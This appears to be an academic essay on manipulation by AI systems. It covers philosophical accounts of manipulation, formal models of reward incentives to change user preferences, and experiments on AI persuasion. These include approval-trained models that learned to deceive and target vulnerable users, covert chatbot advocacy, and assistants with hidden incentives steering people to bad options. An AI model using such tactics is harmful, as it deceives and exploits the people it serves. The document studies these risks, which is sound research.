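Nobody can mention everything, and Breakey accepts that putting the most important points first isn't manipulative when time is short. But lack of time becomes a weaker excuse for selective disclosure as a conversation gets longer, so an AI assistant that can keep answering questions can seldom rely on it. Putting unwelcome facts in the small print is no defence either if the aim is to keep people from noticing them.

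Another defence is that people should expect one-sided arguments and look for the other side themselves. Breakey accepts this where the roles are clear, as with salespeople or lawyers in court. It is less convincing when expectations conflict, as in his example of someone buying a car from a best friend who sells cars. The user is in a similar position if the company describes its assistant as an adviser. She can't look for missing facts if she doesn't know that any are missing.

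Anna can also defend her omissions by saying she believes the omitted facts would lead Bob into error. Breakey thinks this could justify her only in rare and urgent cases. The assistant can't use this defence at all if the user's reasons leave the choice open, because there is then no correct answer that the five missing facts could lead her away from. Selective truth is therefore harder to excuse when the user has no true preference.

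A defensible procedure must therefore include a rule for choosing what to mention. The assistant can't mention every fact, but we can ask whether it would have picked the same ones if the other employer had been paying the commission. If not, the commission determined what the user got to consider.

### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts' verdicts are the same for lies and mostly the same for selective truth, but they differ for questions and pressure. The table applies the accounts to an undecided user. Hidden influence is taken to require a targeted vulnerability, and Klenk's main test is used for his account.

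| What the assistant does | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Induced mistake (Noggle) | Interference with reasons (Renzo) | Carelessness (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid, asks about pay to help her think | No | No | No | No |
| Paid, asks about pay and hides why | Yes | Only if she neglects her free time or takes the question for impartial advice | Only if it keeps her from weighing her free time | Yes |
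| Paid, explains the commission and the question's effect, then asks it | No | Only if she neglects her free time | Only if it keeps her from weighing her free time | Yes |
| Invents layoffs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paid, gives only the true facts that favour one job | Yes | Yes, if she thinks she has heard both sides | Yes | Yes |
| Paid, nags her openly | No | Only if she gives in against her own judgement | Only if it disrupts her efforts to weigh the jobs | Yes |

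Only Klenk's account classifies the paid assistant as manipulative in every row, and it does so without relying on what the user would otherwise have preferred. Its classification of the candid assistant, which discloses its commission, is the most debatable. If the user met the same assistant on the employer's own website, she would expect it to promote the job, and most people would call its question ordinary salesmanship. But if she asked for advice, she wanted help with her own reasons, and disclosing the commission explains why the assistant is asking without giving her that help.

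## AI systems that are rewarded for changing what people want

An influence incentive is a feature of an AI system's objective that rewards the system for changing what people want. Such incentives can arise without anybody intending them. For example, a system that recommends videos can get more clicks by learning what its users like, but also by making their tastes more predictable. A system can also act on an influence incentive without planning to. A recruitment assistant that keeps whichever opening line wins the most acceptances changes its users' preferences because the changes bring in commissions.

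### Four features of manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier definitions of manipulation and finds that they draw on four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It doesn't combine these into its own definition, because each raises difficulties.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward during training. Researchers look for incentives by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. If a path runs from the system's recommendations to the user's preferences and on to the system's reward, the system has an incentive to influence those preferences. But it may never learn to act on that incentive. An untrained system that acts at random could also, with very low probability, behave exactly as a manipulator would. Language models can also pick up manipulative behaviour by imitating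 human writing, so looking at the training objective isn't enough to tell whether a system will behave manipulatively.

A definition of manipulation that requires intent excludes accidents. A system that tries out actions during training might once do something covert, harmful and rewarding, and it would be odd to call that manipulation. But researchers don't agree on how to measure intent in a machine.

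Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. In their view, influence that people know about and accept is persuasion, and influence that they know about but don't accept is coercion. These categories don't cover open nagging, which people may not accept but which often isn't coercive. It is also unclear what people have to be unaware of. It could be how the system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or that it is operating at all.

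Judging whether an action harmed someone requires a comparison. On one definition, an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. If we compare her with how she was at the start, every change is suspect, including the changes in her beliefs when a news app keeps her informed. We could instead compare her with how she would have changed without the system, but then we have to decide whether that means no platform, a competitor's platform, or the same platform with posts in date order. She might also have become more extreme without any of these platforms.

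Of the four features, only harm depends on how well off the person would otherwise have been. A definition based on the other three could therefore protect a user who had no earlier preference, but it would also cover systems that shouldn't count as manipulative, such as one that chooses maths exercises to improve pupils' results. That system has an incentive to change what pupils believe and does so systematically, usually by methods they don't understand.

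### Manipulation without human-like intentions

One way to attribute intentions to AI systems is to define intention without referring to a mind. Carroll and colleagues hold that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about the system's moral status and doesn't excuse its designers. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner give a more exact definition. Roughly, a system intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and had no better option according to its own goals and model of the world. Henry Ashton's definition, based on criminal law, also requires that the system foresees that its action will cause the result and can observe that result. These conditions are hard to check in a language model, because its goals and model of the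 world are not written down anywhere researchers can read them.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues offer a test that depends less on seeing inside the system. They define agents roughly as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. The recruitment assistant counts as an agent because it would drop its remark about ambitious people if the remark stopped working. A careers website that always lists salaries first would not count, because it would keep the same order whatever its visitors did.

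Other accounts don't require an intention to manipulate. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that even human manipulators need only intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how. Klenk's account, which is based on carelessness about revealing reasons, applies to machines because it doesn't require that intention either.

One could still argue that only people have intentions, and that the company is the manipulator. This works when a company designs its assistant to deceive, but less well when the staff asked only for more acceptances and the assistant learned its method in training, because then nobody intended that method. I think the test of adaptation is the most useful of these proposals, since it can show that an influence isn't accidental. But passing the test doesn't make an influence manipulative, because the maths system also adapts when pupils stop learning.

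### A model in which preferences can change

Engineers often describe a system's task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state with a certain probability, and the system receives a reward. The goal of training is to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that collects the most reward over a number of steps called the horizon. The function that determines the reward stays the same throughout.

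Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this last assumption. Their Dynamic Reward MDP has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible "cognitive states" of the person, including preferences, beliefs and emotions
- A, the actions available to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′
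- R<sub>θ</sub>(s, a, s′), the value that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that step

Each reward function R<sub>θ</sub> assigns a reward to every possible step, including steps that occur while the person is in a different cognitive state. A person can therefore object today to what a system would do after it has changed her mind. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to all the reward functions the person could come to have.

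In the model, R<sub>θ</sub> is whatever the best available method would infer from a person's answers at the time, so a lie that changes her beliefs and an experience that changes her tastes can both appear as changes in θ. The model doesn't assume that she has a true preference, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that one true reward function underlies these changes. To recover one, researchers would need either a correct model of the errors in people's answers or a way to put people into an ideal state of knowledge and calm. Preference purification faces the same obstacles.

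### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Suppose a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he has his ordinary preferences at the next step. He values the two actions as follows:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his ordinary preferences | 10 | −100 |
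| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Ordinary Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he does become one, he will want the system always to show it to him, even if he later stops being one, so no policy is best by both sets of preferences.

One natural objective is to satisfy Bob at each step according to his preferences at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, and the system maximises the sum of R<sub>θₜ</sub>(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) over all steps t. Recommender systems that maximise total clicks come close to this, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

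If Bob starts with his ordinary preferences, doing nothing for H steps gives a total reward of 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step gives a reward of −100 at the first step and 100 at each later step, for a total of −100 + 100(H − 1).

| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | −100 + 200 = 100 |
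| 10 steps | 100 | −100 + 900 = 800 |

Over a horizon of two steps, the system earns the most reward by leaving Bob alone. Over three or more steps, it earns the most by changing him immediately, because waiting only delays the larger rewards. His initial objection counts against the change only once, while his approval after the change counts in its favor at every later step.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can change once and never change back. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that maximises real-time reward has an incentive to cause the change once the horizon is long enough. Shortening the horizon doesn't reliably prevent harmful influence, because some of it increases reward immediately. Clickbait gets the next click but reduces the user's trust later, and YouTube explored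 longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Another natural objective is to judge every step by the preferences Bob had at the start. If he starts as ordinary Bob, doing nothing for ten steps scores 100 and showing him conspiracy theories scores −1,000, so the system does nothing. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, doing nothing scores −1,000 and showing him conspiracy theories scores 1,000, so the system keeps showing them. If Bob began to doubt the theories, the system would score highest by making him believe them again, because his new preferences wouldn't count. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

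Judging an AI system by a person's initial preferences doesn't even guarantee that those preferences stay the same. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life and rate every day of it at −10. If the assistant is judged by his initial ambition, it should still keep him writing.

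### Whose preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows what each recommends for Derek, and for Bob over three or more steps when he starts with his ordinary preferences.

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at that step | Changes him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | Those he ends up with | Changes him | Makes him a poet |
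| Initial reward | Those he started with | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had at that step without the system | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at that step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | Those he has at that step, with a horizon of one | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
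| Privileged reward | One set that the designers choose | Depends on their choice | Depends on their choice |
| ParetoUD | All those he could come to have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Several of these objectives resemble standards that philosophers and economists have proposed. Final reward is close to asking whether people are better off as judged by themselves afterwards, and it leaves a system the most freedom to change what they want. Even when the system plans only one step ahead, it receives a reward of 100 for changing Bob, as judged by his new preferences, and 10 for doing nothing. To use privileged reward, designers need something like a purified preference to decide which set of preferences to choose.

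ParetoUD resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule of keeping only the rankings that hold in every frame. A policy must do at least as well as inaction according to every reward function the person could have. Among the policies that meet this condition, the system picks one that no other beats on one reward function without doing worse on another. This rules out turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but it would also rule out much good advice. When a person's possible reward functions conflict strongly, inaction may be the only policy that qualifies.

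The eight objectives therefore either permit influence that seems undesirable or prevent the system from doing much at all. Carroll and colleagues suggest there may be no definitive answer to what is optimal when preferences change. They are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without one.

### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which gives her energy, or leave her alone, which leaves her tired. While she is tired, she values being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once she has energy, she values being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

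Diana's case has the same numbers and transitions as Bob's, so an objective based only on the mathematical structure must treat them alike. For someone who thinks that the trainer should get Diana moving and the recommender should leave Bob alone, no single formula of this kind will produce both results. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if each case has one right answer, the structure alone may not identify it.

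Carroll and colleagues accept that the model is incomplete, but doubt that designers could ever include everything relevant. An especially important omission for defining manipulation is how a preference change came about, which a process account requires. The model records only that the preference changed and how the person rates the change. The trainer might remind Diana that she always feels better after a run, or might tell her falsely that her doctor had called with alarming test results. If both messages got her off the couch and she gave them the same values, the model would represent them as the same action.

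### Models trained on approval

Developers of chatbots increasingly want to train them on feedback from users, such as a thumbs-up after a conversation. A system can earn approval by being helpful or by influencing the person who gives it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users in settings that resembled ordinary use. The models reliably learned to win approval through manipulation and deception. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

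This targeting is hard to explain as an accident, since the models' behaviour depended on whether manipulation would work. It is also hard to detect. If 2 percent of users were vulnerable, an auditor who checked conversations with 50 random users would have about a 36 percent chance (0.98<sup>50</sup>) of finding no vulnerable users. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what such training can teach a model, but not how often the manipulation would work on real users.

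Training each model on its own user's preferences would not remove the incentive to change them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues for such training because averaged preferences fit few people well. The paper lists manipulation and value lock-in among the risks and proposes managing them with safety limits that apply to all users. But if users construct their preferences while talking to the model, a model that keeps learning from their ratings and edits will partly learn from its own earlier influence.

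### Learning that a system cannot influence

Some researchers try to change how a system learns its goals so that it has no incentive to influence people. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, because banking offers easier rewards.

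A child who wants the highest reward will ask the mother, even if asking her loses 1 point whichever career follows, because the child still gets 10 − 1 = 9 points instead of 1. The child is deciding what to do by choosing whom to ask, rather than learning what to do. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable.

If both parents would say "doctor", the child has a different reason to misbehave. In a computer simulation of this case, an agent that hadn't asked anyone gave the two careers equal weight. It therefore estimated its reward for going straight for the banker's money at 4.9, which is half of 10 minus a small penalty of 0.1 for moving. Asking either parent would have committed it to the doctor's reward of 1, so it learned not to ask. A paid assistant could have a similar reason never to ask a user how much she values her time.

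A learning process is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the system's actions don't change. For example, if a system learns its goal by asking one of two parents, and the parents are certain to agree, asking either one reveals what they both think. A system can still influence its goal even if it can't make any one goal more likely. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program's goal is a win for White or for Black, and the program will play the side it is supposed to help. Before the toss, the program can swap the goals assigned to heads and tails without swapping the sides it will play. Each goal still has a probability of one half, but the program can now achieve either one by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

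Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by using a counterfactual. For example, a system could pursue the goal people would have written down if nobody had switched it on, rather than the goal they will write down in an hour, which it could influence. It then gains nothing by writing down a goal itself. The drawback is that people might want to modify the learning process while the system is running, such as when something goes wrong, and a process they can modify this way will almost certainly be riggable.

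### Ignoring effects that pass through preferences

A related method, proposed in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022), gives a system credit only for effects of its actions that don't pass through a part of the world marked as "delicate". A part is delicate if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's preferences are an example.

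To calculate this, designers choose a default action and estimate how the person's preferences would have developed after it. They then score every other action as though it had led to those same preferences. Suppose the recruitment assistant earns $100 per acceptance. With the earlier figures for 1,000 users, the comparison table brings in $48,000, the question about pay $56,000 and the remark about ambition $61,000. If the table is the default and the openings work only by changing users' preferences, a path-specific objective scores all three at $48,000, so the assistant no longer earns more reward for making the remark.

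The system could still use the remark for some other reason, and 130 more users would then take the job than if it used the table. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar limit in a simulated recommender system whose users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Path-specific training slowed this preference drift without much loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. The method makes a system safe only if influence the system has no incentive to exert is unlikely to do harm, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call stability. Experiments on framing suggest that constructed preferences are often unstable in this sense, since an innocent choice of wording can affect them as much as a calculated one.

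### Choosing a baseline when every question shapes the answer

Both methods compare what the system does with a baseline, but an undecided user has no uninfluenced preference to use as that baseline. The job she chooses depends on which of the two ways she is asked. Switching the assistant off doesn't reveal what she really wants either, because the question might then come from a friend or a form from one of the employers.

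Designers could stipulate a baseline, such as serving whatever preference the user would have stated if asked to choose directly. Armstrong and colleagues do something similar in their simulation, where the default policy is to go straight to the mother, so her answer is correct by definition. For the user with two job offers, a baseline of asking for a direct choice would favour free Fridays, while a baseline that used the question about pay would favour the salary.

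Even if people construct their preferences in the moment, engineers can remove an assistant's incentive to change them by choosing a baseline set of preferences that the assistant can't control and basing its reward on that. The assistant would then be indifferent to how its questions change users' preferences, but engineers couldn't claim that the baseline is what users truly want.

Indifference also falls short of what people expect from an adviser. An assistant that gained nothing from any of the three openings might pick one at random. It would still be careless by Klenk's standard, because it wouldn't have chosen the opening to help users understand their reasons.

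### Limits on how preferences develop

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence preferences and propose to govern how they do it. Their model keeps beliefs separate from preferences. It also separates the system's actions from the structure of the interaction, such as how it presents information, which designers and institutions can control. The system pursues its best estimate of the person's well-being, within five limits:

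- Inner coherence limits conflict between the person's momentary wants, goals, commitments and values.
- Reflective endorsement limits how much the person regrets the course of events, as judged by her preferences at the end.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast her preferences may move from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity requires that errors in the factual beliefs behind her preferences don't grow.
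- Empowerment requires the system to protect her future options more strongly when it is less certain what she wants.

The proposal combines several of the standards for judging influence. Like purification, inner coherence makes a person's attitudes consistent, and it has the same weakness, because people can often resolve a conflict in more than one way. Reflective endorsement relies on approval after the event, so Bob's change would pass, because he would approve of it once he had become a conspiracy theorist. Empowerment is close to Sugden's concern for opportunity, and it suits undecided people well. For example, an assistant could suggest that the user ask the employer offering higher pay about a four-day week before she gives up either offer.

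Bounded influence needs a baseline, and Kanwal and Tran would vary it with the setting. It might be minimal intervention for some systems and a human tutor for an educational one. The limit applies to the size of a change, whatever its cause. Suppose the recruitment assistant's baseline is the comparison table, and a user who has seen it has a 48 percent chance of taking the better-paid job. If the limit is 10 percentage points, the remark about ambition breaks it by raising the chance 13 points, while the question about pay is allowed because it raises the chance by 8. If the assistant truthfully reported that the firm was about to go bankrupt, and the chance fell to 10 percent, that 38-point change would break the limit by far more than the remark did.

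Epistemic integrity is the limit that depends least on a true preference or a baseline. At minimum, it requires that an assistant not increase the user's errors. This would stop an assistant from inventing layoffs, whatever the user wanted beforehand. It might not stop a paid assistant from hiding its commission, because a user who already believed the assistant was impartial would be no more mistaken than before.

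Kanwal and Tran don't claim that their five limits are the only correct ones. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, and that somebody has to decide which changes count as improvements. Their objective of well-being would at least rule out an assistant that only maximised its commissions. But if both jobs would be equally good for the user, an assistant could pursue her well-being, respect all five limits, and still choose which question to ask based on its commission.

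## Three standards applied to experiments on AI persuasion

The recruitment assistant is an invented case, but researchers have given real AI systems similar goals and measured how much the systems influenced people. We can apply the three standards (the ethics of nudging, autonomy and process accounts) to what those systems did.

The people in these experiments agreed to take part, so an unfavourable verdict on an AI system's conduct doesn't mean the researchers wronged anybody. The verdict applies to a company whose assistant treats its customers the same way.

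### Open argument

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, each person rated a stance on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuader was either an AI system or a human, and the humans included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

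In the first two experiments, AI systems moved people about 14 points further towards the assigned stance than the control conversation did. The debaters moved them 8.3 points, or 9.7 after coaching that included practice against the AI. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a professional canvasser.

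The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. An AI limited to human length and speed made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for 75 percent. Correlations across 13 groups can't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. People were also poor at noticing false claims, since the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

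The researchers told the AI to persuade people by giving them information, because this strategy had worked best in the group's earlier experiments with almost 77,000 people. In those experiments, the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

The ethics of nudging gives little reason to object to these conversations. People could see that their partner was arguing for a stance, and they could leave after the second exchange. A strict disclosure rule would also require the researchers to tell people whether they were talking to an AI, which they did not do.

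The accuracy of the claims matters more for autonomy, because someone would probably disown her new view if she discovered that the claim that convinced her was false, but she has little reason to disown a view she formed from accurate facts.

Process accounts differ on whether the accurate claims were manipulative. The AI didn't hide that it was arguing, and a true claim need not induce a mistake or interfere with anyone's reasons. But Klenk's test is about why the influencer chose a method, and here effectiveness clearly guided the choice. For the donation experiment, the researchers switched to giving concrete facts about what each donation achieves, because earlier work suggested that dense information is less effective at getting people to act. A company that chose its assistant's arguments this way would be careless in Klenk's sense even if every argument were sound.

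By the same test, the debaters would count as manipulative if they picked their arguments to win the cash prizes. That seems harsh, because people expect debaters to argue for a side.

### Eight weeks of covert advocacy

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied an AI that hid its attempts to persuade. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. They secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against each user's own view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The chatbot could do this only where it fit naturally into the conversation, at most once per conversation and in one or two sentences.

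The other two groups kept the ordinary chatbot for the next eight weeks. One of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that plainly argued against their view.

Velez and colleagues measured support for a basic income with three questions. Eight weeks of covert advocacy moved people 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, and the single open conversation moved them 0.36. When the researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes-or-no vote, the covert advocacy raised support by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from no effect, and the open conversation raised it by 21 points.

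Covert advocacy fails the disclosure requirement. The consent form mentioned that participants might encounter persuasive information, but such a general notice doesn't help users recognise the influence when it happens.

Under Christman's 1991 conditions, the advocacy violates a user's autonomy if she would have resisted it had she noticed what was going on. The experiment offers some indirect evidence. Users in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot felt biased and was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. These answers suggest mild dissatisfaction with the chatbot, but they don't show what users would have thought of an instruction they knew nothing about. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion measures how far attitudes move, not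 whether people consider the influence legitimate. Without that information, we often have to guess whether the influence violates autonomy.

The main process accounts classify the covert chatbot as manipulative because it concealed its aim and took advantage of users' belief that they were getting impartial help. The researchers also used an automated method to find an instruction that made the chatbot raise the topic often, naturally and equally on both sides. Those criteria suit a chatbot meant to go unnoticed, but they don't ensure that its remarks help anyone think about basic income.

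The experiment also contains a small test of the argument from construction. Of the 1,422 people in the covert group, 99 had been neutral about basic income, so the researchers picked the chatbot's side at random. If manipulation means moving someone away from a true preference, the chatbot could have manipulated the other 1,323 people but not these 99, unless their neutrality was a settled judgement. That result is odd because the chatbot followed the same kind of instruction with everyone, and process accounts avoid it.

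### Hidden incentives in purchases and personal problems

An experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, is closer to the case of the paid assistant. Each of the 233 participants considered three imaginary situations. Some people considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others considered personal problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation came with a written request describing what the imaginary user needed, and four options. One option suited the request best, and the others had drawbacks, such as a price above the user's budget or an expensive subscription attached to a cheap product.

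Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again. There were three assistants, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4o:

- A neutral assistant tried to benefit the user.
- An assistant with a hidden incentive earned 100 points for steering the user to one particular bad option, 50 for another bad option and none for the best one.
- A third assistant had the same incentive and a list of psychological tactics, including flattery and false urgency.

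In purchase decisions, people moved to a harmful option in 61 percent of cases with the second assistant, 60 percent with the third and 28 percent with the neutral one. The paper's abstract instead gives 62 percent for the second assistant and 36 percent for the neutral one. For personal problems, the shares were about 42 percent with either incentivised assistant and 13 percent with the neutral one.

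The purchases are among the rare cases where we can tell that someone was led away from what she wanted, because she asked for a tracker within a budget and ended up with one above it. However, the budget belonged to an imaginary shopper, and participants might have been more careful with their own money. For the personal problems, the researchers relied on studies of which ways of coping usually help to choose the best option. Those studies are evidence about what is good for people in general, and a participant who preferred to avoid a difficult friend wasn't necessarily mistaken about what she wanted.

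The hidden incentive is wrong under nudge ethics, but asking whether people are better off as judged by themselves is a poor way to detect the problem here. Among people making purchases, 87 percent of those who used the second assistant and 79 percent of those who used the third called it helpful. Only 13 and 29 percent, respectively, mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys could conclude that these assistants served their users well.

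A shopper who learned about the points would probably reject both the influence and the purchase, so the incentivised assistants seem to fail the autonomy standard. They were also manipulative under process accounts, since they concealed their aim, tried to induce bad choices and used whatever worked. Poor advice can leave someone just as badly off as manipulation, and more than a quarter of the purchase decisions got worse after people talked to the neutral assistant, but it doesn't count as manipulative under process accounts.

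Sabour and colleagues showed the options in random order, so their results come from the conversations and not from any product's position. A shopping assistant could influence people more subtly, without saying anything misleading, by putting a sponsored product first or adding it to the basket by default. The experiments with hot chocolate and energy-saving upgrades suggest that the assistant could disclose the sponsorship and lose little influence. It would then meet the main conditions of nudge ethics, but it would still fail Klenk's test if the sponsorship determined the order.

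### Counting manipulative replies

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried to measure manipulation directly. They tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an initial view on a public policy, on how to divide money between two investment funds, or on two food supplements. They then either talked to the model or read cards with arguments and reviews, and gave their view again. They could also act on that view, for example by signing a petition or committing part of their bonus.

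In both versions of the experiment, the model had a hidden goal of promoting one side. In the first, the researchers told it to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. In the second, they didn't ask for such cues and told it not to deceive anyone. Another AI model checked the replies about public policy and found at least one cue in 30.3 percent of them in the first version and 8.8 percent in the second.

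More cues did not reliably produce more influence. On public policy, both versions moved people more than the cards did on three of the four measures, but the two versions did not differ significantly. On investments, the version instructed to manipulate was better at strengthening views people already leaned towards, but not at reversing views or getting people to commit money. On supplements, it reversed more people's views. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while maligning other people was associated with more.

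Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the harm of a manipulative process from the harm of its results, which fits well with process accounts. But counting cues measures only part of the process. More than 91 percent of the second version's replies on public policy contained no manipulative cues, although the model was pursuing a goal it hid from the user throughout. A reply can contain only calm, accurate statements and still be part of a one-sided selection. Both versions would therefore be manipulative under the hidden influence account and Klenk's test, and both also fail the disclosure requirement.

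The cards were also one-sided, so comparing the conversations with them shows how much a conversation adds to slanted information, but not how much the slant itself affects people.

### Opinions that people help to write

An AI system can also influence people without arguing with them. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an AI suggested sentence completions that favoured one side. Participants wrote short essays on issues including the death penalty and whether felons should be able to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey afterwards, participants' attitudes had moved towards the AI's position, and most were unaware of the bias.

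*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) reported a similar effect on people writing about social media. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that in the newer experiments, biased suggestions influenced people more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers attribute this to users effectively writing the biased views themselves. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a later study of how people write with AI, reviews evidence that people who rely on AI may become more passive and more open to its biases.

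Nudge ethics would permit these suggestions if the company disclosed the bias, since a writer can ignore any suggestion she dislikes. But warning writers before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift in their attitudes. The experiments on defaults showed the same weakness in this standard.

The suggestions are also hard to judge by asking people whether they stand by their views. A writer who accepts a phrase has in some sense approved of it, and after defending a position she may sincerely endorse it, as people did in the choice blindness experiments. It would be more informative to ask whether she would still hold the view after learning that someone had slanted the suggestions.

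Autonomy and process accounts differ most when a slant is accidental. In these experiments, the researchers deliberately chose suggestions that favoured one side, and the influence was hidden. A commercial writing assistant might lean the same way because of its training data, without anyone at the company wanting to influence users. A user could have equally good grounds to disown what she had absorbed, so her autonomy might suffer equally. But nobody would have targeted her weaknesses or chosen a method of influence. Process accounts therefore explain why most people would call such an assistant biased rather than manipulative.

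### The verdicts compared

The table gives the verdict on each AI system as if a company had used it on customers without their consent to an experiment.

| Conduct | Nudge ethics | Autonomy | Process accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open argument with accurate claims (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Largely acceptable | Acceptable | Manipulative only by Klenk's test |
| Open argument with false claims (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Passes on disclosure and refusal, but people may judge themselves worse off once they know the facts | Objectionable if people would disown the view on learning the facts | Manipulative by Klenk's test, and by other accounts if the AI misleads on purpose |
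| Covert advocacy in everyday chats (Velez and colleagues) | Fails disclosure | Objectionable if users would reject the secret instruction | Manipulative |
| Hidden incentive to recommend bad options (Sabour and colleagues) | Fails disclosure, though most users are satisfied | Objectionable | Manipulative |
| Hidden goal, with or without instructions to manipulate (Akbulut and colleagues) | Fails disclosure | Objectionable if users would reject the hidden goal | Manipulative in both versions, though one uses more cues |
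| Slanted writing suggestions (Williams-Ceci and colleagues) | Acceptable with a warning, even if the warning has no effect | Objectionable if writers would disown the view on learning of the slant | Manipulative if the slant is deliberate |

The verdicts under autonomy are conditional because data are missing. To settle them, researchers would have to explain the influence to participants and ask whether they reject it, preferably in more than one wording. An auditor needs much less information to apply process accounts, because an AI system's instructions and reward often show what it was trying to do.

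### Large effects and manipulative effects

In the experiment on basic income, the less manipulative method had about ten times the effect. But the two groups received very different amounts of persuasion, so the result doesn't show that concealment makes persuasion weaker. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw the chatbot mention basic income. When it did, its sentences on the subject totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

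Rarity alone doesn't explain the difference. Velez and colleagues estimate that covert advocacy moved the people it reached by 0.068 standard deviations, still far less than 0.36. A passing remark is probably less persuasive than a sustained argument.

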